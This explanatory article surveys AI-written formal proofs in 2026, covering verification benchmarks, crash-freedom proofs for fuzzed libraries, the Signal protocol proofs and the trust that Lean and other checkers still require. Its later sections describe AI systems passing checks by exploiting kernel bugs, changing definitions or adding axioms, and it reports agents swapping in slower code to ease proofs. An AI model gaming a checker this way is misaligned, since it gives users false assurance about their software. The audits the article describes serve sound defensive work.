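Fifteen references mistakenly used "and" instead of "if". In the search program, the same mistake would turn "if k is less than i, then a[k] differs from x" into "k is less than i and a[k] differs from x", which no program can make true for every k. Four other problems were impossible for different reasons, two because they depended on open conjectures in number theory.

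Claude wrote valid specifications for 159 problems (98.8%) but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. A specification counted as valid if an agent compared it with the description and found no error, which is a weaker standard than proof. Sosso and colleagues then inspected the agent's arguments. In 13 problems, the description allowed several reasonable readings, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference.

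On the 78 CLEVER problems with a sound reference and no other defect, Claude wrote and verified programs for 70 and GPT-5.4 for 72. When Claude worked from its own valid specifications, it completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%). Sosso and colleagues conclude that CLEVER no longer separates the strongest models, and that much of its remaining difficulty comes from how it is scored.

Proving programs correct would not have exposed all the bad references. Claude verified programs against 34 of them, often because the error made the reference too weak. The equivalence test also has a gap, because it treats any two specifications that no program can meet as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues recommend clearer descriptions, automatic checks of the references, and harder tasks that involve several functions or whole repositories.

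### Programs made of several functions

A verifier usually checks each function separately and relies on contracts, meaning preconditions and postconditions, to reason about calls to other functions. Suppose one function sorts a list and another runs a binary search on the result. If the sort's contract specifies only that the length stays the same, the verifier cannot prove that the list is sorted when the search begins, so verification fails even though both functions are correct.

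In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can write contracts that fit together. They removed the contracts from 400 Dafny programs of two to five functions each. In 300 of these, each function passes its result to the next. Models had verified over 58% of programs in earlier single-function tests, but the best model verified at most 2% of these 300, even with eight attempts per program. Most models verified less than 1%.

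This comparison overstates the effect of combining functions because the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, DafnyBench supplies the contracts and removes the hints inside functions, whereas Xu and colleagues removed the contracts.

To build the test, Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 translate 1,200 Python programs into verified Dafny with contracts. The model worked in small pieces, checked each one with Dafny and revised the program up to ten times. It succeeded with 564 programs (47%). The near-zero scores therefore reflect the difficulty of writing all the contracts at once more than the limits of what an agent can do with a checker. Still, Xu and colleagues report that the difficulty persisted when they gave models more computation during the test.

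### Repairing contracts with a model checker

An agent can also improve contracts by studying how functions call one another. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built BMC-Agent, which works on code without specifications. Claude Sonnet proposes a contract for each function. A bounded model checker, usually CBMC, then checks each function separately, replacing many of the called functions with their contracts.

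In one example, a function reads four bytes starting at address p. The agent first proposes the precondition that p is not null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable at p. Every caller in the program checks the length before the call, so the agent strengthens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the function passes verification.

This kind of repair can hide a real bug, because a strong enough precondition rules out any counterexample. So BMC-Agent uses the solver to check that the known callers satisfy the new precondition. It also tries to reproduce suspected bugs by running the real code. But if the function is public, an outside program could still call it with too few bytes.

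The agent added nothing on code from an Amazon library that CBMC could already handle. On 29 Linux driver tasks, each with a known error, it raised the number of errors found from 10 to 18. Sun and colleagues proposed 42 fixes to Linux based on the agent's reports, and the maintainers had merged 14 by 23 November 2026.

They confirmed another 68 defects in eleven other projects. Of these, 51 were in projects that a public service fuzzes continuously, but 32 of the 51 were in the bootloader u-boot, which joined the service only in 2026. When BMC-Agent finds no bug in a function, the result holds only up to the chosen bound and under contracts that a model wrote.

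### Whole repositories

Proofs about large projects depend on many definitions and lemmas in other files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 proof tasks from Lean repositories. Models were less likely to complete a proof the more it depended on other parts of the repository. Provers trained mainly on mathematics transferred poorly to these tasks.

Missing lemmas also make proofs slower and more expensive. On 460 *VeruSAGE-Bench* tasks without the supplied lemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded 87% of the time, but the average task took 31 minutes and cost $52, compared with 15 minutes and $14 on the full set with lemmas.

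In the most demanding test, agents had to write both the code and the proofs for a whole repository. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 repositories into Lean, with 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove in total. Given 90 minutes per repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 27 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though Claude was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Stronger models have come out since.

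GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications. It completed well over half of the repositories because its failures were concentrated in a few of them. If the failures had been spread evenly, it would have had about one chance in 5,000 of proving all 63 specifications in a repository of average size. The specifications it failed to prove in a repository typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not found.

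Of the 82 complete repository solutions in Vero, 80 used at least one lemma to help prove several specifications. This count covers all models and includes a version of the test with the code supplied. People had already divided the work into lemmas when Claude Opus 4.7 reproved every lemma in Iris, but the agents in Vero had to do that themselves. Specifications that needed no such lemma had a pass rate of 84% in the main test, compared with 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

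Agents usually settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when different code might have been easier to verify. But in five cases, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This let it prove all 250 specifications involved, compared with 201 for the original code. The new programs were less efficient, which the specifications allowed because they did not cover speed. *Maestro* (2026), a system that divides coding and proving among several agents, forbids its coding agent to slow a program down just to simplify the proof.

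## Proofs about existing software

Before AI systems could write proofs, verifying a substantial program took experts years. Verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory), took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, an optimising C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proof has eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Both teams developed code and proof together, so they could rewrite a routine that was hard to reason about. An existing library is harder to change in this way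 because other programs depend on its behaviour.

In autumn 2026, two projects used AI agents to prove properties of software that was already widely used. Anthropic and the company Theorem proved one modest property of many libraries, while Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of part of a single library.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic and Theorem took their libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library in the service has at least one fuzz test, a small function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to some part of the library. For a parser that reads JSON, a common text format for data, the test might look like this:

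```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_json(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Because the test has no expected output, it already amounts to a general claim, namely that the parser can cope with any bytes at all. To turn this into a theorem, one only has to replace the inputs that the fuzzer happens to try with all inputs up to some size:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, no run of the test program fails.

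A failure here means a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. Memory-safety errors need a separate mention because many do not cause a crash. For example, a program that reads one byte past the end of an array usually gets whatever value is stored there.

The same statement applies to both an image decoder and a spreadsheet reader, so nobody has to work out what each library is for. The programmers who wrote the fuzz tests had also picked out the functions that handle untrusted data.

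The theorem concerns machine code, so the next step is to compile the library and its test into one complete program for the RISC-V processor. A model in Rocq specifies how each instruction changes the machine's state. It also describes the Linux process around the program, including what happens when the program requests memory or exits. Claude then has to prove in Rocq that no run of this program, on any allowed input, reaches a failure.

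### What happens when there is a bug

If the program can fail, the theorem is false, and Claude has to find the fault and patch it before it can finish. Heartbleed, a well-known flaw that researchers found in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, illustrates how a proof gets stuck on a bug. One computer could send another a short message and ask for its contents back, to check that the connection was still alive. The message included a number k, the claimed length of those contents. In outline, the receiving program did this:

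```
k := the length claimed in the message;
copy k bytes from the message into a reply;
send the reply
```

The contents started after three bytes of other data. If n is the real length of the message, the copy is safe only when 3 + k ≤ n. A prover would have to show that this holds at the copy command, but nothing earlier in the program implies it. An attacker could send a message of a few bytes with k = 65,535, and the reply would contain tens of thousands of bytes of neighbouring memory, sometimes including passwords and secret keys. The program would normally keep running, so a test that only checked for crashes would miss the flaw.

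The fix was to discard any message whose claimed length did not fit. After such a check, 3 + k ≤ n is true on every path that reaches the copy, so the proof can continue.

A theorem proved after a repair applies only to the repaired library. People who run the old version remain exposed to the fault until the maintainers accept the patch and they install it. The failed proof is still useful to them because it shows where the fault is.

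### How much Claude proved

The project covered 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. Even a JSON parser with only 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, so their code already had fuzz tests. A fuzzer may need a very specific sequence of bytes to reach a faulty line in the right state, but a prover has to deal with that line anyway because the theorem covers every input that can reach it.

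The project also directly compared proof with random testing on a Python interpreter written in Rust with seven planted bugs. Random tests missed five, and the proof caught them all. Seven bugs are too few to show how large the advantage is in general, and longer testing might have found more of them. The result also depends on which theorem is being proved. A bug that made the interpreter calculate 2 + 2 as 5 would contradict a theorem about arithmetic, but a proof that the interpreter never crashes could easily miss it.

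### Why the proofs are so long

Part of the explanation is the level at which the proofs work. In the division program, q := q + 1 is a single command, and the substitution rule deals with it in one step. If q is stored in memory, a simple compiler might turn the command into three RISC-V instructions:

```
lw    a0, 8(sp)      // copy q from memory into register a0
addiw a0, a0, 1      // add 1
sw    a0, 8(sp)      // copy the result back to memory
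```

For the first instruction, the proof must show that the program may read the address sp + 8. For the second, it must account for the result wrapping around at 32 bits. For the third, it must show that the four bytes the instruction writes do not overlap the input, the program's own instructions or any other value that a later step relies on. It must also show that the three instructions leave the other registers and the rest of memory unchanged and that the processor has moved on to the right instruction. A person reading the C code takes nearly all of this for granted.

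Loop invariants, too, have to describe registers and memory rather than named variables. A theorem about the complete program also has to cover every instruction that a run can reach, including those in functions from outside the library that the JSON parser calls for tasks such as allocating memory. The parser's 391 lines do not include these functions.

| Software | Level of the code | Lines of proof per line of code |
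|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Source code in Rocq | about 8 |
| seL4 | Mainly C | about 23 |
| JSON parser | RISC-V instructions | about 1,600 per line of C |

The last ratio is about 70 times that of seL4, although the property is far weaker. seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it never crashes. The difference is probably due to who wrote the proofs as well as the level of the code. Human experts had good reason to look for short, general arguments, since they had to write and maintain every line. A model can repeat almost the same argument a thousand times, which takes only computing time as long as the checker accepts it.

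Andrews and Zhang, whose agents worked from the C source of the standard Python interpreter, needed far less text. By November 2026, a second agent had accepted the work on 4,071 functions. The development covered 16% of the interpreter and came to 613,318 lines of Lean, or about 150 for each accepted function, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. But these theorems establish less than those of Anthropic and Theorem, because they are about Lean copies of individual functions rather than the instructions of a complete program.

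### Cost and reuse

Leip, writing about Zellic's similar proof for x86, points out that the checker and the model of the machine only have to be built once and can then be reused for every program a project verifies. Each program still needs its own statements, but these are much smaller than the proofs. Lemmas about common code can also be reused. If many programs contain the same compiled memory allocator, one proof about it can cover them all, provided the proof does not depend on where the allocator is in memory.

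Proofs about the library's own code are harder to maintain. A small change to the source can make the compiler use different registers or reorder the instructions, and a new compiler version can do the same even if the source hasn't changed. An agent can repair the old proof, but this work has to be repeated after every release. For seL4, where people maintained the proofs, this was a strong reason to rarely change the code.

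Few savings have been measured so far. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with contracts and automatic proof, and reports that assurance became roughly 20 to 40 times cheaper. At that ratio, the 20 person-years spent on seL4 would have shrunk to between six months and a year of one person's work. But the SPARK agents wrote new code, so they could choose a form that was easy to verify. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the savings when agents verify a library that somebody else wrote years ago.

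Lower costs also change which programs are worth verifying. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that much cheaper verification will let people afford to verify far more software. He also argued that they will want to, because they would rather have a proof about AI-generated code than review it by hand. The 123 libraries are consistent with the first claim, since it is hard to imagine anyone paying experts for years to verify a few hundred lines of JSON parser, however many programs use it.

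### Limits of the crash proofs

The theorems hold for RISC-V programs that run on a single thread and contain their own copy of the C library musl. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem's own remark that most users instead run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc. A dynamically linked program loads a shared copy of the C library when it starts, so an update to that copy changes the code that runs even though the program itself stays the same.

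The bugs that Claude found are likely to matter to these users anyway, because a length check missing from the C source is missing whichever processor the code is compiled for. The proofs transfer less easily, because another compiler may treat undefined behaviour differently and glibc may do something that musl does not. Zellic's work on x86 removes some of these restrictions, but so far only for its own examples. The theorems do not cover faults that need two threads to interfere with each other.

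What the theorem covers also depends on the choice of entry points. Suppose a parser has an option to accept comments in its input, and the fuzz test never turns it on. The theorem then doesn't cover runs that use the code for comments, so a program that turns the option on could still crash. The same is true of any function that the tests never call.

The 64 MB limit also excludes some bugs. For example, the overflow in binary search needs an array of about a billion elements, and a 64 MB file cannot contain that many integers. A compressed file of that size might expand into them, and the theorem would cover that case because it limits the size of the input, not the program's memory use.

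Most important, a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Proving that parsers and decoders never crash is still valuable, because programs use them on files from strangers, and memory errors in them, like the flaw in FFmpeg, can let an attacker take over a computer. A proof that rules out those errors protects users from such attacks even if the parser sometimes misreads a number.

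### What AlphaProof Code proved about Signal

The Signal protocol, used by the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages, encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code proved security properties of libsignal, the library that serves as the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs are about the library's instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit version of the ARM processors found in most phones.

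Two parts of the protocol are involved. The first, PQXDH, is a handshake that lets two people who have never communicated agree on a secret key. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps replacing the key during the conversation. In a simplified version, each phone protects the first message with a key c₁, then computes c₂ = H(c₁), deletes c₁, and repeats the process for each later message. H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who steals c₃ therefore cannot recover c₁ or c₂, so the earlier messages remain secret, a property called forward secrecy.

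The thief can still apply H to c₃ to get c₄, c₅ and every later key. To prevent this, the phones regularly agree on a fresh random secret s and mix it in, so that the next key is H(c₅, s) instead of H(c₅). A thief who knows c₅ but not s can no longer follow the conversation. This recovery is called post-compromise security. The real protocol gets its fresh secrets from two kinds of exchange, one conventional and one designed to withstand quantum computers.

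Chaudhuri and colleagues proved both properties, the secrecy of the handshake, and authentication, which means an attacker cannot impersonate either person. They describe the proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation. Earlier proofs about protocols usually concerned a mathematical description of the messages, which the code might not follow.

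Working with machine code also reveals whether the compiler has removed steps that protect secrets. A programmer may overwrite an old key with zeros to delete it, but a compiler can drop that command if nothing reads the memory cell afterwards. The compiled program then leaves the key in memory, even though the source code appears to delete it.

No proof of this kind is unconditional, because nobody has proved that the underlying mathematical problems are hard. Cryptographers handle this in two ways, and the work on Signal includes both kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encrypted data reveals nothing without the right key, then shows that no sequence of permitted steps gives an attacker the secret. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any efficient algorithm and accepts a tiny chance that the attacker succeeds. It shows that anyone who could break the protocol could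 also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Computational proofs are more realistic but usually much harder to construct.

### How the work was divided

People were more involved in this project than in the work on crash proofs, because no general statement captures what Signal is meant to guarantee. The researchers used several models to translate the protocol's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. A team of agents running on Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by changing the theorem.

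Other agents audited the result and marked the places where a person should look again. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that these places made up one percent of the codebase. One percent of 6.5 million lines is about 65,000 lines, which is a lot for a few experts to read carefully.

Sources differ on the size of the proof. The summary attached to Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives over three million lines of Lean. The announcement's text, as Schneier quotes it, gives over six million, which agrees with the 6.5 million in the technical report.

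The project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. To check that the method could find any, the researchers also applied it to older versions of Signal with flaws that its developers had fixed long ago. AlphaProof Code identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. This is good evidence that the specifications are not vacuous, since the old versions would have satisfied vacuous ones. It is weaker evidence that the system would find an unknown flaw, because the models may have learned about the old flaws from public descriptions in their training data.

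EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the libsignal proofs cover only a small test program that uses the library for sessions and messages between two people. This program plays the same role as the fuzz tests did for the other libraries. The theorems do not cover functions the program never calls, or the apps that millions of people use to read and write their messages.

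### Which property is stronger?

Secrecy is a much more demanding property than the absence of crashes, but a program can satisfy it and still crash. For example, a messaging program that stopped with an error before sending anything would reveal no secrets. The table compares what each property would exclude on its own.

| Fault in a messaging program | Absence of crashes and memory errors | Secrecy of messages |
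|---|---|---|
| Sends messages without encrypting them | allowed | excluded |
| Uses the same "random" secret every time | allowed | excluded |
| Copies a key from neighbouring memory into a reply | excluded | excluded |
| Crashes before it sends anything | excluded | allowed |

The third fault caused Heartbleed. A secrecy theorem about machine code covers everything the program sends, including anything it sends by accident, so proving it requires ruling out this fault and at least any other memory error that could expose a key.

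The properties also differ in what their proofs assume an attacker can do. For the crash theorems, an attacker can only choose the input, and each run can be judged separately. Secrecy cannot be judged from a single run, because an attacker may observe many messages, alter some of them and steal a key halfway through. The theorem has to limit what the attacker could work out from all of this together. No test can show directly that an attacker learns nothing, whereas a crash is easy to see when it happens.

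A program can satisfy many contracts and still fail at its task. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an agent implementing the secure login protocol SSH swapped two fields when calculating its keys. The prover accepted every obligation, and the opening handshake with OpenSSH, the most widely used implementation, succeeded, but the first encrypted packet failed. The contracts evidently did not specify the order of the two fields, so the proof did not rule out the error that one test against an independent program revealed.

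In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) argues that people should name the program and the property proved instead of calling software "formally verified". When only a few groups could do such work, readers could usually assume that a theorem was serious, because researchers had spent years on it and their reputations depended on it. Other scientists also reviewed the results and built on them, though Keles notes that CompCert and seL4 still turned out to have bugs. An AI system can now easily produce a huge proof of a trivial property, so a proof's length no longer indicates that its theorem matters. Keles credits both Anthropic and DeepMind with stating the limits of their theorems.

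The two projects chose to focus human effort on different things. The crash proofs used one general statement for 239 entry points, so they could be extended to new libraries with little new specification work. For Signal, experts had to decide what an attacker can do and which secrets must stay safe after a theft, and those decisions are of little use for verifying a database or a web browser. Making proofs easier to produce does not remove this specification work, which may become the larger part of the effort for programs whose purpose is harder to state than Signal's.

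## What a checked proof still takes on trust

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. Whether the real program behaves as the statement suggests also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what people think it means. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, says in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) that one needs to trust only the kernel to trust a result proved in Lean. That is roughly right for a mathematical theorem whose statement everyone understands, but relying on a theorem about software requires trusting more than the kernel.

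### The layers

| Layer | What an error there could do |
|---|---|
| Formal statement and its definitions | The proof is valid but establishes a property that nobody wanted |
| Model of the language or machine | The theorem is true of the model, but the real program behaves differently |
| Proof checker and its logic | The checker accepts a proof of a false statement |
| Compiler and runtime | The program that runs differs from the one in the theorem |
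| Hardware | A correct program computes a wrong result |

All programs, verified or not, depend on compilers, hardware and runtimes (the code that programs rely on while running, for instance to allocate memory). A proof therefore adds only the statement, the model and the checker to what people must trust.

A proof about machine code, like the one Leip describes, removes the need to trust the program's compiler, but never the need to trust the hardware. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor had a fault that made it calculate 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A program that did this division would have given the wrong answer even if it had a valid proof that assumed correct division.

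The checker in turn depends on its logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier work showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory stays consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals added, which are infinite sizes so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove they exist. If that assumption led to a contradiction, Lean could prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. The faults people found in 2026 were much more mundane.

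### A verified compression library

The C library zlib compresses data in a vast number of programs. In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved theorems about it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the result on a slide with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems, in simplified notation, is

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

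for every compression level and all data d shorter than 1,024³ bytes, or about 1.07 billion.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. The experimenter first deleted the theorems and documentation, in case Claude gave up early on code it knew to be verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 test runs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a fault in the Lean runtime and another in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files.

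The runtime fault was in a C++ function that allocates 24 + n bytes for an array of n bytes. The sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴. In a 156-byte ZIP file, the stated size of the compressed data can be 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which makes the sum 23. The program then tries to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into a 23-byte space and can overwrite whatever comes after it. This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in binary search.

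The other fault was that the ZIP reader requested the amount of memory specified in the file without checking it against the file's real size. A tiny file that specified several exabytes made the program stop with an out-of-memory error.

Neither fault contradicts the theorems. The proofs covered compression and decompression, but nobody had proved anything about the ZIP reader, and every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works. The theorem above also covers only data that the library compressed, so it would not apply to a hostile file. If the ZIP reader had checked the claimed size, neither attack would have worked, though the runtime fault would have remained for other Lean programs. A fix for the runtime fault was still pending when the account appeared.

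*A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists security fixes for zlib, the C version. They correct errors that include a buffer overflow in a function that writes compressed files, and a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. Lean-zip's code had no such errors, partly because Lean rules out most memory errors even in unverified programs.

When someone compiles and runs a verified Lean program, its guarantees depend on Lean's compiler and runtime as well as the kernel. The runtime is easy to overlook when describing a proof. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy* for the L4YAML project, for example, describes the project's guarantees as being as strong as the Lean kernel.

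### A false proof that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one repeatedly halves it when it is even and multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, both accepted the disproof. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

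*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) attributes the bug to the kernel's handling of nested data types, such as a tree in which each node contains a list of further trees. The kernel replaces the container, here the list, with an auxiliary type that it generates. If the container had a parameter that none of its fields used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there was enough to prove "false", from which every other statement follows.

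Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates what users write into the kernel's language, rejects such expressions. Triggering it required a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura opposes banning such programs, since an attacker could also tamper with stored proof files. The kernel therefore has to catch every error by itself.

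Nanoda's bug was unrelated to Lean's. Nanoda didn't check a type's name in one kind of expression. A fix had come out a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the false proof passed an older version, which wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

AI systems helped find other faults that summer. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol with a kernel bug fixed on 22 July. After the false Collatz proof, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. They found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

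The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits had a different cause, a fault in a runtime function that extracts substrings. The kernel's logic was sound, but Lean's editor still marked the nonsensical argument as checked. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

A soundness bug makes a checker's past approvals weaker evidence than people thought, but it does not make existing proofs wrong. An ordinary human proof is very unlikely to have used the Collatz bug by accident. Rerunning the proofs with a repaired checker solves the problem, though this can take a lot of computing power and memory. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recounts trying to compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 cores and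 500 GB.

### Simpler kernels or more of them

Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) argues that systems like Lean and Rocq build too much into their kernels. Several soundness bugs in Rocq, for example, came from the kernel's handling of pattern matching in recursive functions. Proof assistants such as HOL Light start from a few basic axioms and construct data types and recursive functions from them outside the kernel, so a mistake in that construction cannot make the logic contradictory. Lean's history supports Paulson's argument. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that Lean 4's kernel gained nested data types and fast arithmetic on large numbers for performance, and that soundness bugs were introduced in the process.

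Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers this, since nanoda caught all the mistakes that the search with OpenAI's system exposed. But that was a deliberate search for bugs, so Paulson's point about published proofs still stands. A second checker helps because two separately written programs seldom have the same bug, but it helps less against a system that can look for a bug in each and combine them.

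Lean's developers have since started to simplify the official kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean 4.35.0 also comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of "false". The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent.

The official kernel checked that proof, but the apparent circularity would be a problem only if the proof happened to exploit a bug in that kernel, and other kernels can check the proof too. A more practical concern is that con-leche runs on Lean's own compiler and runtime. The developers therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. To get a false proof past both versions, an attacker would probably need similar faults in two separate compilers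 or runtimes.

### Proofs written by an optimising system

People who write proofs make honest mistakes, which the checker is good at catching, and they have little reason to look for flaws in the checker itself. An AI system that is rewarded for accepted proofs will keep any attempt that passes, even one that passes only because of such a flaw. Suppose one attempt in a million exploits a flaw by chance. A person who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly never exploit one, but if an AI system makes ten million attempts to prove a false theorem, the checker will accept about ten bogus proofs on average.

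The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Lean users used to worry about this much less. One user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a record of their discussions, thought the most realistic abuse was academic fraud. In December 2025, Jason Rute wrote in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that AI systems had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks. The false Collatz proof appeared seven months later.

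Most of the flaws to look for are of three kinds:

| Flaw | Why it can pass | Audit that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A changed definition | The proof is valid, but a familiar word or symbol has a different meaning | Read the statement and every definition it uses |
| An added assumption | The proof is valid only if an unproved claim is true | List the axioms |
| A skipped check | Part of the proof never reached the kernel, or a bug let it through | Rerun the proof with an independent checker |

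In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried these audits on six small, flawed files that Lean had built successfully. Listing the axioms exposed the flaws in two files, and rerunning the stored proof exposed the flaw in another. The other three had misleading types or definitions that passed every automatic check and could be found only by reading the files.

The easiest way to audit a proof is to list the axioms it uses. Lean has three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. An extra axiom may stand in for an unfinished proof, or for the result of a calculation done by compiled code instead of the kernel, in which case the proof also relies on Lean's compiler being correct. Rute's rule of thumb is that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

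### Reading the statement

A wrong statement can be hard to spot. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberately misleading version that in effect replaces "p + q equals n" with "p + q − n equals 0". Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

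Buzzard's post lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

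A short statement can also depend on a lot of other code. Buzzard's example is a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions it needs take about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in such an exact list would probably make the theorem false.

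That reasoning does not carry over well to software, because a specification that is too weak is usually easier to prove.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind a website written by AI. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. In many other cases, a file proved something about its own definition, while the page discussed the real thing the definition was supposed to represent. A program can differ from its formal model in the same way.

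Lean's recommended tool for untrusted proofs, comparator, automates much of the audit. A person first writes the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. The AI system submits its proof separately, and comparator checks that the statement and all its definitions match the trusted ones, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the chosen kernels accept it. A person must still check that the trusted file states the right theorem. The choice of kernels matters too. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could exploit the Collatz bug even through comparator.

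Langley points out that once the statement is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists. Mathematicians often also want to know whether a written argument is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof published with it. Such a mismatch would hardly matter for a program, because its users rely on the theorem and not on an explanation of it.

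### A small base that many people share

Defenders of formal proof can reply that users of unverified software have to trust every line. Rute argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that a well-designed proof system leaves only a small amount of heavily inspected code to attack. In the Signal work, for example, the part that people have to trust is less than half a percent as long as the proofs. A fix to Lean's kernel also helps everyone who uses it, but a bug in shared code can affect everyone too, as the memory fault in Lean's runtime did.

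The argument is stronger for the kernel than for the statement and the model, which may be large and specific to one project, so fewer people examine them.

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton reject the argument on broader grounds. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they opposed program verification because they thought a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and reused its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make the same objection to AI-written mathematics, because AI produces proofs much faster than people can read them. They also raise the problem of regress, since any checker must itself be checked.

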